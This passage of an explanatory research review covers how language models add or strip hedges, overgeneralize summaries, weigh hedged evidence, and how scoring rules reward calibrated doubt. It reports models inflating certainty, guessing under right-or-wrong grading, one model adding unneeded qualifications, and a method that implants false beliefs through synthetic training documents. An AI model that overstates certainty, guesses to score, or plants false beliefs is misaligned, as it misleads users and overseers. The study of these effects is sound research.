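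Tentative sentences changed the most. In the science tasks, every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the least certain originals and lowered the certainty of 20% to 50% of the most certain ones. Some of this is unavoidable, since a sentence that already sounds certain can't become much more certain. But if that were the only cause, increases and decreases should be about equally common, and increases were more common.

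Rewriting text as news distorted it more than paraphrasing did. Claude and Gemini used phrases common in science journalism, such as "Scientists have discovered", and lost the hedges in the process. Shorter output explained only part of the increase in certainty. Belem and colleagues also tested whether models strengthen the claims they already treat as true, and found no meaningful relationship. They suggest that preference training may contribute, since reward models often penalize hedges, but they did not test this.

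When each model paraphrased its own output five times, the scientific sentences changed mostly on the first pass, while the radiology sentences kept getting more certain. Claude Haiku had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one pass and 40% after five, while the share with lowered certainty hardly changed. Later passes had less effect than the first, since raising 20% of the remaining sentences each time would have brought the total to 67%. The radiology sentences had about three times as many epistemic markers per 100 words as the scientific ones, which may have left more for later passes to remove.

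Larger models didn't reliably have lower distortion rates. In the news task, the rate was 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 55.7% for the larger Claude Opus 4.7, but it was about the same for GPT-5.4 (46.1%) as for GPT-5.4 nano (44.3%). GPT-5.4 raised certainty in 15.1% of its rewrites, so it lowered certainty about twice as often.

How models rewrite whole documents may matter more for search than how they rewrite single sentences. When models paraphrased, summarized or rewrote 500 research abstracts, 15% to 25% of the claims changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. The researchers treat this result as preliminary because they haven't validated this version of the judge, which rated the claims' certainty, against human ratings.

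In the news task, telling models to preserve the original's certainty, keep its meaning and invent nothing made them about as likely to lower certainty as to raise it. They still distorted certainty in 41.9% of rewrites, down from 64.3%.

### Broader claims without fewer hedges

A summary can also overstate research by applying a result to more people than the study covered. Shortening "the drug reduced pain in 60% of the patients in this trial" to "the drug reduces pain" removes no hedge but makes a broader claim. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) looked for such changes in ten models' 4,900 summaries of research abstracts and articles. They counted a summary as broader if it dropped a quantity such as "60%", moved a result from the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

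Summaries by DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B had broad conclusions more often than the originals did, by 26 to 73 percentage points depending on the model and prompt. Claude models did best, with no significant difference between their summaries and the originals. For 100 medical articles, the researchers also compared the models' summaries with those by experts at *NEJM Journal Watch*, which reviews medical research for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. If half of the experts' summaries had broad conclusions, for example, about 83% of the models' would.

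Telling models to avoid inaccuracies backfired, making the odds of a broad conclusion about 1.9 times as high as with a plain request for a summary. Lowering the temperature, which controls randomness, from 0.7 to 0, the least random setting, reduced the odds by 76%. But Belem and colleagues found that distortion of certainty was 9% to 20% higher at temperature 0. The studies used different models and measured different changes, so a developer can't assume that one setting will reduce both problems.

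A summary that is broader than its source can still be correct. Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries with their sources but didn't judge whether the evidence supported the broader claims. Switching to the present tense may do no harm when many studies agree. But a user who asks for a summary of one study can't tell from the summary that the model has broadened the study's conclusion.

Language models may write general scientific statements without quantities because they rate such statements too highly. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), models rated them higher than laypeople and scientists did. ChatGPT-5 also preferred this style for reporting results, while the human respondents disfavored it.

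### Comparison with human journalists

People strengthen claims too. Earlier research that Belem and colleagues cite suggests that about 30% of scientific findings are inflated in press releases and news. The comparable figure for the models is the share of rewrites that strengthened claims. In the news task, this ranged from 15% for GPT-5.4 to about 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Gemini models, with Claude Opus 4.7 at 32%. Some models therefore inflate findings less often than the press does and others more often, although the studies used different texts and measures.

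Belem and colleagues also ran their judge on human-written news reports about the same findings. Certainty rose or fell in 23.9% of those reports, compared with 44% to 75% of the rewrites by the five models in the table. The comparison isn't controlled, because the journalists could draw on interviews and other context, while each model was given only one sentence.

### When rewriting adds hedges

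Newer models can instead hedge too much when someone asks them to check claims. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. When the prompt asked for a paragraph that would hold up under peer review, GPT-6-astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the original claims and retracted 7.9%. In paragraphs that analyzed results, it added 1.3 qualifications per 100 words that nothing in the text supported, while the originals contained 0.04. Claude Opus 5.5 added almost none. No model added unsupported qualifications when the prompt asked only for polishing.

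Much of this caution was justified. Two doctoral students read the full papers and checked a set of changes GPT-6-astra made under a stronger prompt. They agreed that 18 of the changes were retractions, and both judged 13 of those warranted and only one unnecessary. The added qualifications were less useful. Of 60 qualifications from three models, both students judged 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong.

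When another model deleted only the qualifying parts of the sentences, two AI reviewers nevertheless scored the paragraphs an average of 0.82 points out of 10 lower overall. Part of that drop may reflect lost content, since scores fell more where the deletions were longer. Still, a developer who selected papers by such scores could end up favoring unneeded hedges rather than penalizing hedging.

*Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compares AI-drafted notes from medical visits with the versions clinicians approved. In the passages they rewrote, clinicians added hedges more often than they removed them. The drafts may have been too certain, or the clinicians may have wanted to protect themselves. Either way, a knowledgeable reviewer can restore doubt to a text, but nobody does this for web pages that go unreviewed.

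### When rewritten text returns to the evidence pool

*What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026), an audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos, found that about 16% of the sources cited by four AI search engines were AI-generated. One model's output can therefore become another model's evidence, though the figure doesn't show how many of those pages restate hedged research.

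Once that happens, the evidence pool can become overconfident even if no filter rejects a hedge. Suppose calibrated writers supply 500 flat claims, 90% of which are true, and 500 hedged claims, 60% of which are true. As in the earlier examples, readers assume these same rates when judging how likely each kind of claim is to be true.

| Change to the pool | Share true | Average stated confidence | Overconfidence gap |
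|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Rewriting makes 20% of hedged claims flat | 75% | 78% | 3 points |
| Rewriting makes 40% of hedged claims flat | 75% | 81% | 6 points |
| Rewriting makes all hedged claims flat | 75% | 90% | 15 points |
| A filter drops all hedged claims | 90% | 90% | 0 |

If no writers in the pool are overconfident, the filter leaves calibration intact, as explained earlier. Rewriting still damages it, because it keeps every claim but presents some weak ones as strong. A developer who checked only whether hedged documents survived the filters would miss this problem.

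Rewriting errors also make wording a poorer guide to the evidence when they balance out. Suppose rewriting makes 100 hedged claims flat and adds hedges to 100 flat ones. The overconfidence gap stays at zero, but flat claims are now true 84% of the time instead of 90%, and hedged claims 66% of the time instead of 60%. Instructions that only equalize increases and decreases in certainty, as the one to preserve certainty did, would not fix this.

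Hedging in published research has declined since chatbots became popular, though the cause is uncertain. Using a collection of 44,946 machine-learning papers, Jang, Lee and Choi (2026), in *SciZoom*, found 23% less hedging in papers from after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 than in earlier ones. They suggest that AI-assisted writing produces more confident prose. But hedging in *Science* had been falling for decades before ChatGPT, and the later group includes conferences missing from the earlier one.

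The size of the decline is also hard to attribute to AI editing alone. Jang and colleagues cite an estimate that language models had substantially modified about 22.5% of computer science abstracts by September 2024. If that share held throughout the later period, even removing every hedge from the modified abstracts would barely account for a 23% drop. The share may have been higher in machine learning or in 2025, and authors may have picked up the style from AI text they read.

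A search system that favors assertive sources can also amplify the overconfidence that AI rewriting introduces. Suppose ten websites each publish an independent AI rewrite of the same hedged medical report, and each rewrite has a 20% chance of sounding surer than the original. There is an 89% chance that at least one does, so a search system that picked the most assertive version would pick an overconfident one 89% of the time. A system that ignored tone would do so 20% of the time.

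## Whether language models use the hedges they read

Keeping hedged text in an evidence pool helps a model's calibration only if the model gives a hedged claim less weight than a flat one. The readers in the earlier examples did so by assumption, giving flat claims a 90% chance of being true and hedged claims a 60% chance, but a language model may weigh them differently.

The pool in the first worked example has 750 flat claims, 80% of them true, and 250 hedged claims, 60% of them true. A model that gives every flat claim 90% credence is overconfident about those claims by 10 points. If it also gives the hedged claims 90%, it is overconfident about them by 30 points and about the whole pool by 15. Dropping the hedged claims would then reduce its overconfidence to 10 points. Keeping them results in less overconfidence than dropping them only if the model gives them less than 70% credence.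 The model can therefore discount hedged claims imperfectly, as long as it makes more than two thirds of the reduction from 90% to 60%.

Models encounter hedges in the documents they train on and in the text they read while answering, and researchers have studied the latter much more.

### Markers placed before an answer

Early work found that epistemic markers strongly affected models, but not in the ways their meanings would suggest. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) added 50 markers to trivia questions, one at a time. For example, they might follow a question about the capital of France with "I think it's" or "I'm certain it's" as the start of the answer.

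GPT-3's accuracy on the same questions varied by more than 80 percentage points depending on the phrase before the answer. It answered 14% of the questions about capital cities correctly after "We realize it's" and all of them correctly after many other phrases. Across four sets of questions, its accuracy averaged 47% after phrases that weaken a claim (hedges) and 40% after phrases that strengthen one (boosters). Most of that difference came from verbs such as "realize", which presuppose that what follows is true. The gap was smaller for GPT-4, which scored 82.2% after hedges and 79.3% after boosters.

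The researchers looked for an explanation in a popular training corpus. On question-and-answer websites, markers of uncertainty tended to appear in answers and markers of certainty in questions. Someone asking for help might write "I'm certain I followed the instructions", and someone replying might write "I think it's the battery". A model that had learned this pattern could produce better answers after "I think it's" without treating the phrase as a sign of doubt. A filter that penalizes hedging would also remove more answers than questions from such websites.

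In these prompts, the marker introduced the model's own answer, so the experiment doesn't show how much weight a model gives to someone else's hedged claim.

### Acting on a hedged claim

*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested that more directly. Five models controlled access to a computer system. Each read a stored note about a user named Alice, then granted, denied or escalated her requests. The note said Alice was an administrator, but she had only viewer access. The table shows the share of requests each model wrongly granted.

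| Wording of the note | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 72B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat claim | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Flat claim, "a user states" | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| "Probably" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Rumor has it" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 81% depends on the mix of requests in the test, so the drop in that rate when the note contains a hedge is more informative. Every model granted fewer requests when the note said "probably", although three of the five still granted between a quarter and two fifths of them. The source of an unhedged claim mattered much less, and crediting the claim to a forged "system of record" had the same effect as giving no source.

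Most of the models treated "reportedly" like a flat claim, although journalists use the word for things they haven't confirmed. Putting a warning label next to a flat claim didn't work reliably either. In a related test, a label saying that nobody had reconciled the note reduced Claude Sonnet's wrong grants from 77% to 18%, but it had no effect on GPT-4o mini or Qwen 72B. When the note was correct, the label made Claude Haiku escalate 74% of the requests it should have decided.

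The results show that hedges change what models do, but not that models give hedged claims the right credence. A model that refuses every request after reading "probably" may be treating a claim that is 80% likely as if it were 10% likely. The rate at which a model grants requests isn't the probability it assigns to the claim. Access decisions also reward caution, so a hedge may count for more here than in an ordinary answer.

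Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, found an effect in the same direction with many more claims. They took 3,462 false claims, such as "London is the capital of France," and worded each in 19 ways. They analyzed 16 open models with up to about 30 billion parameters, using only facts that each model had gotten right beforehand. They counted a model as persuaded by the London claim if, after reading it, the model answered yes when asked about London and no when asked about Paris.

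Claims with weak wording, such as "might", were significantly less persuasive than average, as were reports of what someone else believes. Commands such as "Remember that" and appeals to authority were more persuasive. Strong wording, such as "definitely", made no significant difference, which may help explain why Wan and colleagues found that a more confident tone didn't make web passages more convincing to models. Adding emphasis to a flat claim seems to do little, while adding a hedge reduces its influence. People responded similarly in the trivia game with the AI helper Marvin.

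The comparison only ranks the wordings, so it doesn't show how much "might" lowers a model's credence in a claim. "Suppose London is the capital of France" also ranked as persuasive, which suggests that the models sometimes answered as if the claim were true without giving it more credence.

### Judging hedged falsehoods

A hedge can also make a model more lenient toward a false claim. van de Sande, Acar and colleagues (2025), in *On Fact and Frequency*, started with 211 false statements about climate change. For each of three models, they kept the statements the model had correctly called false. They then had another language model reword each statement in six uncertain ways, such as adding "may" or "it is believed" or turning it into a question, and checked the results by hand.

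The three models were small versions of GPT-4o, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V2. They stopped calling the statement false in 24% to 28% of cases. By the paper's counts, the figure was 44% to 50% for "it is believed" and similar phrases. Wording that made a claim sound possible or probable had similar effects.

A changed verdict isn't always a mistake. "Some people believe the earth is flat" is true, and adding "may" to a false claim often leaves it without a clear truth value. van de Sande and colleagues therefore take no position on which verdicts were right. They also counted every response other than "false" as a change, including those that only repeated the statement. Some verdicts might have changed after any rewording.

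The result still matters when a model checks facts before text enters an evidence pool, because an author could get more false claims past the model by writing "it is believed that" in front of them. This is a reason to penalize such phrases or remove them before the check, though the models still rejected about three quarters of the hedged falsehoods.

### Guesses that contain the right answer

In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with several kinds of supporting text and asked for an answer and a confidence level. Some texts gave a sound explanation, while others reached the right answer through guesswork or a vague memory. In one example, the question is which part of an animal cell converts food into energy, and the text says only that a discussion brought mitochondria to mind.

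The table shows the results for science questions. The last column is the overconfidence gap.

| Model | Supporting text | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | None | 67.0% | 85.1% | 18.1 points |
| GPT-3.5 | Guess or vague memory | 85.4% | 83.5% | −1.9 points |
| GPT-3.5 | Sound explanation | 84.1% | 94.3% | 10.2 points |
| GPT-4o | None | 73.0% | 92.5% | 19.5 points |
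| GPT-4o | Guess or vague memory | 88.0% | 90.2% | 2.2 points |
| GPT-4o | Sound explanation | 91.5% | 98.6% | 7.1 points |

Both models adopted answers from guesses about as often as from sound explanations. Their stated confidence was 8 to 11 points lower after a guess, but Kim and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in confidence between reliable and unreliable evidence. If the drop is real, weak evidence lowered the models' stated confidence but had little effect on which answers they chose.

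The small gaps in the table depend on the guesses always being right, which meant that using them could only help. On trivia questions, guesses raised GPT-3.5's accuracy to 97.1% while its confidence stayed at 81.8%, so it was underconfident by 15 points. Wrong guesses would be a better test of whether models discount weak evidence. The study did include wrong evidence stated as fact, which lowered accuracy on the science questions to 57.2% for GPT-3.5 and 67.5% for GPT-4o.

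Kim and colleagues also compared stronger and weaker versions of correct evidence, such as a reputable source versus an anonymous post, or a controlled experiment versus an eyewitness account. The stronger versions raised both models' stated confidence but didn't always improve their accuracy or calibration.

### The estimate and the evidence behind it

Many hedges describe how much evidence there is, as in "a small study suggests". To use such a hedge, a model has to give up the claim more easily when new evidence arrives. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this with coin tosses in *Same Answer, Different Future*.

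Suppose one coin has landed heads once in two tosses and another has landed heads 20 times in 40. Someone who started with no opinion about either coin should put the chance of heads at 50% for both. If each coin then lands heads once more, the estimate should rise to 60% for the coin with two earlier tosses but only to 51% for the coin with 40. Li and colleagues call the estimate the content of a belief. Its weight is the number of new observations it is worth:

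weight = *m* × *a* / *S*

Here *m* is the number of new tosses, *a* is how strongly the final estimate still depends on the old evidence, and *S* is how strongly it depends on the new evidence. For an ideal observer, the weight equals the number of tosses the old estimate was based on.

The researchers gave nine open models, with 8 billion to 397 billion parameters, either a full record of earlier tosses or a summary of the counts, then added new tosses and asked for an estimate. Sixty-four earlier tosses should have a weight of 64. Their actual weight ranged from 20 to 53 when the models saw the full record and from 9 to 151 when they saw the summary, depending on the model and the question. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. If 12 of 16 new tosses land heads, an estimate of 50% should rise to about 55%. It would rise to 66% if the earlier tosses had a weight of 9, and to only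 52% if they had a weight of 151.

The three smallest models gave a summary the weight of a few dozen tosses, whether it reported 8 or 64. Such a model might correctly repeat that a survey covered eight people and still give its result about as much weight as the result of a survey of 64.

The models also had trouble using information about a source's reliability. In another version of the task, a source gave an estimate, and the prompt said that the source's earlier reports had been accurate either 95% or 55% of the time. An ideal observer would discount the estimate according to that record and drop it once the tosses contradicted it. Of the six models the team studied most closely, only Qwen3-32B did both.

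Writing out the reasoning largely solved the problem with counts. When three of the models wrote down the old and new totals before answering, they gave 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67, whether the tosses came as a summary or a record. Among commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon came close to 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave a summary 55% to 73% of the weight of the record. Reasoning before answering might also help a model use a hedge such as "in a small study", but most hedges don't come with exact counts as the coin tosses did.

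### Recognizing a cue without using it

A model can recognize that a source is unreliable and still not take this into account. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models conflicting reports from two sources, along with each source's track record. They then swapped the track records and measured how much the models' choices changed. They separately asked the models which source had the better record.

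Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source 99.5% of the time, but swapping the sources' records had no effect on how often it sided with each source. GPT-6 Sol identified the better source every time and always switched sides when the records were swapped. The swap changed Claude Opus 4.7's choices by 33 percentage points and GPT-5.4's by 6. In two Qwen models, adding an explicit principle for weighing evidence increased the effect of the swap by 39 and 47 points, compared with presenting the same evidence in a structured list.

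*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a model checks a suggested answer and explicitly rejects it, but the suggestion still determines the model's final answer. Suggestions also had more influence when the model already leaned toward them. A hedge may therefore give the least protection when a weak claim matches what the model would have guessed.

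These studies tested track records and suggested answers, not hedge words, but they show that asking a model whether a text sounds uncertain is a poor test of whether the uncertainty affects its answers.

### Training on documents marked as false

The difference between recognizing a warning and using it is even clearer in training. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models to accept false facts in *Believe It or Not*. For each fact, they used a language model to generate 40,000 documents, such as news articles and academic papers, written as if the fact were true. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Most of the experiments used Llama 3.3 70B.

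The false facts ranged from plausible events, such as a golfer turning down a move to another tour, to absurdities, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance. The researchers say a model believes a fact if its answers are consistent with that fact, both when they ask about it directly and when it matters only indirectly. As an indirect test, they asked a model that had learned that cakes should be baked at 450°F to write software for a smart oven.

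They then tested whether a warning would prevent the belief. In one version, every document opened with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another, the notice also summarized the false story and identified its errors. A third notice called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan". The notices weakened belief in the absurd facts but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones. When the researchers asked the model whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily identified them as false.

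Only one variant kept the model from believing any kind of false fact. The researchers trained the model on conversations instead of documents, and began each conversation by telling it that the facts were false but that it must pretend they were true. Once they removed this instruction, the model's answers no longer reflected the false facts. An instruction to pretend also weakened the belief in document training, but didn't eliminate it. Conversations with an ordinary warning worked no better than documents with one. Slocum and colleagues suggest that, with the instruction to pretend, the model learned to use the false facts only in role-play, so its ordinary answers didn't change.

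The apparent credibility of the documents mattered little, although *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) had suggested that models can learn during training to trust documents that look reliable. When Slocum's team replaced the people and institutions in the documents with famous or invented ones, or removed them, the strength of the belief hardly changed. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened it on some tests, but that edit changed much more of the text.

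The false beliefs typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents that all supported the same story, which limits what these results imply about web text. Few hedged claims are repeated that often and that consistently, so one tentative page probably wouldn't have a comparable effect, though a health claim that thousands of websites repeat might.

### Hedges inside training sentences

A disclaimer at the top of a document differs from a hedge inside a sentence. In the experiments with notices, the rest of each document consisted of unhedged claims, and the model learned to predict the words of those claims. A preprint is similar if its first page warns that it has not been peer reviewed but its abstract states the findings without hedges.

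When a language model trains on "X may cause Y", it learns to predict the hedge along with the other words. It may therefore learn to write "may" whenever it describes the link between X and Y. But it could also learn a strong association between X and Y and answer "yes" without a hedge when someone asks whether X causes Y.

No published study seems to have tested which of these happens. A direct test would train copies of one model on the same invented claims, worded flatly for one copy and with "may" or "probably" for another. Researchers would then ask each copy how likely the claims are and have it make decisions that depend on them. Only checking the answers for hedges wouldn't be enough, since a model could learn the style without becoming less confident. Li and colleagues propose a related experiment that would train one model on examples that resemble evidence and another directly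 on the resulting probability, then compare how quickly each revises its estimate when new evidence contradicts it.

### Consequences for filtering

The evidence favors keeping hedged pages in the text a model reads while answering. Models usually give less weight to claims with "probably" or "might", so removing those pages would discard information they can use. The case for keeping hedged pages is weaker when the hedge is "reportedly", or when the model detects signs of unreliability but doesn't act on them. It also isn't known whether models discount hedged claims enough to pass a threshold like the 70% in the opening example.

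For training data, the answer depends on the missing experiment. If models learn hedged claims as facts, filtering out those claims makes the models less overconfident, as in the opening example. Supporters of a penalty would then have a good argument even if the hedged claims were perfectly calibrated. Labeling weak claims would be an alternative, but the notices Slocum's team put at the top of documents were also labels, and they mostly failed.

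If models do learn the hedges along with the claims, the same filter discards useful information and widens the gap. A developer could filter hedged claims out of the training data but leave them in the search results the model reads.

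## Ways to score text without penalizing honest doubt

A scoring rule can reward doubt that matches the chance of being wrong. Such rules only work when someone can check the answer, which is usually possible for training questions but often isn't for claims on web pages. Methods for rewarding models' answers are therefore more developed than methods for scoring sources.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

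Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that language models keep making up plausible falsehoods partly because most tests reward guessing. Under the usual grading, a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero. A model with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points by guessing and zero by answering "I don't know", so guessing scores higher on average whenever the chance of being right is above zero.

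Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. On the other 40, the first responds "I don't know", while the second guesses and gets 4 right. If the score counts only correct answers, the second model gets 64 and the first gets 60, although the second has made 36 false statements and the first none. Developers who choose between models by such scores will pick the one that guesses.

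Kalai's team checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its rubric might rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer containing made-up facts. They conclude that adding a few special tests for false statements won't help much while the main tests keep rewarding guesses. They propose changing the main tests to penalize errors and state the penalty in each question.

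### Penalties for wrong answers

*Honesty over Accuracy*, by Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), applies this idea to training, in a method called Reinforced Hesitation. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *L* points. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right can expect

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

points for giving it. Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which rearranges to

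*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

At *L* = 1, the threshold is 50%, and at *L* = 9 it is 90%. An answer with a 70% chance of being right scores, on average, 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points under the smaller penalty and 0.7 − 2.7 = −2 points under the larger one. The developer can therefore use *L* to set how sure the model must be to answer, without counting hedges.

The researchers trained copies of a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, on competition mathematics with different penalties for wrong answers. With no penalty, the model got about 88.6% of the problems right and 11.4% wrong. With a penalty of 1, it got 87.6% right and 6.25% wrong, nearly halving its errors. A penalty of 10 cut errors to 2.75%, but the model declined to answer 34% of the problems.

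Telling a trained model about the penalty for wrong answers works less well than training it with that penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues gave 11 leading models exam questions in mathematics, medicine and science, with stated penalties of up to 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even though more than 10% of their answers were wrong.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) found somewhat more flexibility. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 obscure factual questions, and the models abstained more as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to everything.

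The same experiment shows how grading can discourage a useful fix. The researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. This lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.71 to 0.61 under ordinary grading, but raised it from 0.46 to 0.55 when the question stated a penalty of 1 for errors. The fix also helped the other three models when errors were penalized, so a developer using that test would have adopted it.

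Abstaining is an imprecise way to express doubt, though. Answering "I don't know" withholds a guess that could be useful even if it is only 60% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues say tests still need to be adapted to phrases such as "I would guess".

### A reward for stating the right confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, let the model keep its uncertain answers by having it state a confidence *q*, between 0 and 1, with each one. The reward is

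reward = correct − (*q* − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score introduced earlier. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and a wrong one earns −0.81. At 50% confidence, the rewards are 0.75 and −0.25.

If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

*p* − [*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²] = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

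In the last form, the model's stated confidence *q* doesn't affect *p*², and the other term is zero only when *q* = *p*. The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right, which gives it an expected reward of *p*². Because *p*² grows with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has 30%, their expected rewards are 0.36 and 0.09 when the model states its confidence honestly. Claiming certainty about the better answer would reduce its expected reward from 0.36 to 0.20.

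Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the squared term alone, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer, state 0% confidence and earn a perfect score. Some other penalties for miscalibration fail even when combined with a reward for correctness. If a developer replaces the squared error with the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident errors without limit, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns about −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns 0. The deliberate error scores better than any honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that models trained this way often ended up stating extremely low confidence and refusing to answer.

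The squared-error reward is closely related to penalties for wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a hypothetical decision at every confidence threshold from 0 to 1, where the system uses the answer if the stated confidence reaches the threshold and abstains otherwise. Adding up the scores for all these decisions and doubling the total gives exactly the reward that Damani's team used. Stating 60% confidence can therefore serve both a reader who needs only 50% and one who needs 90%, while "I don't know" is right for only the second.

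Damani and colleagues trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards and, separately, with their squared-error reward. One training set contained mathematics problems, and the other, HotpotQA, contained questions that require facts from several paragraphs. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result for ordinary rewards first and the squared-error reward second.

| Training set | Test questions | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
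|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 37 → 3 points |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | 53.9% → 56.2% | 46 → 21 points |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9% → 72.7% | 26 → 10 points |
| Mathematics | Five other sets | 52.5% → 50.9% | 49 → 25 points |

Accuracy hardly changed, but calibration improved greatly. Most of the gain came from the reward, since asking the ordinarily trained model to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 37 points to 34. On unfamiliar questions, the error was still large, at 21 to 25 points, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right.

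Accuracy may suffer more on hard problems. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), a model trained with the squared-error reward solved 32.8% of the problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics contest, while one trained with ordinary rewards solved 42.5%. On an easier set, they solved 90.2% and 90.4%, respectively.

One possible reason is that *p*² gives a weaker incentive to improve than the ordinary reward does wherever *p* is below one half. When a model improves its chance on a problem from 5% to 10%, for example, the ordinary reward rises by 0.05, but *p*² rises by only 0.0075. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) points out a related weakness, that a right answer at 0% confidence earns no more than a wrong one, and proposes rewards that always rank a right answer higher.

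Mohamadi and colleagues found that models trained for specific error penalties scored higher than a model trained with a squared-error reward whenever errors carried a penalty, although a well-calibrated model could in theory serve every threshold. A developer who already knows how serious errors will be may therefore do better with a fixed penalty, while stated confidence suits a model whose users have different needs.

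### Matching hedges to measured confidence

Most people write "probably" rather than "0.65", and a model can learn to use such words consistently. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) describe Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, a method that needs no answer key. They sampled ten answers from a model for each training question and estimated its confidence in each answer as the share of the other samples that didn't contradict it. They then added a matching hedge to each answer, using a scale based on research into how people interpret such phrases. "Possible" stood for 40% to 55%, "likely" for 55% to 70%, and "certain" for more than 90%. They then trained the model on the hedged answers.

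Faithfulness is the match between how sure an answer sounds and how consistently the model gives it. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to the model's consistency. OLMo2 13B, an open model, scored 0.52 before training on a set of questions about obscure facts. Asking it to express uncertainty raised the score to 0.58, and the training raised it to 0.78. The improvement carried over to two other sets of questions, and accuracy fell by only 0.5 to 3.6 points across the three sets.

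This method could make the hedges in a model's answers more informative. Earlier comparisons found them to be weak guides to accuracy. But a model that consistently repeats a mistake will learn to call it "certain". The squared-error reward would penalize that model because the reward is based on the right answers.

### Four policies for sources

For a web page, a developer often has no answer key and can't ask the author the same question ten times, so the choice of policy matters more. Suppose a small trial finds that people who took a supplement had fewer migraines, and the trial report concludes that the supplement "may prevent migraines". A blogger with no other evidence reads the report and writes that the supplement "prevents migraines". Suppose also that claims based on trials like this one turn out to be true 60% of the time.

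As before, readers take "may" to mean 60% and an unhedged claim to mean 90%. A model that receives both pages averages their confidence levels with equal weight. The table compares four policies.

| Policy | What the model uses | Confidence that the supplement works | Difference from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete hedged text | Blog at 90% | 90% | +30 points |
| Ignore hedges when scoring pages | Report at 60%, blog at 90% | 75% | +15 points |
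| Store each claim with its stated confidence | Report labeled 60%, blog labeled 90% | 75% | +15 points |
| Weight sources by track record | Report at 60%, blog corrected to 50% | 55% | −5 points |

Deleting hedged text takes little work because it needs only a word list or a classifier. In this case, it removes the original evidence and keeps the exaggerated copy. It is also the easiest policy to game. The trial's researchers can get their report accepted by deleting one word, and the developer then loses the only page that stated the evidence accurately.

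A filter that ignores hedges scores relevance, completeness and whatever else the developer values, but gives "may prevent" and "prevents" the same score. The hedge stays on the page for the model to read. This policy needs no maintenance, and writers gain nothing by changing their hedges to suit the filter. But evasive pages pass as easily as careful ones, and the policy doesn't correct for repetition. If ten blogs copy the same exaggeration, the average rises from 75% to 87% without any new evidence about migraines.

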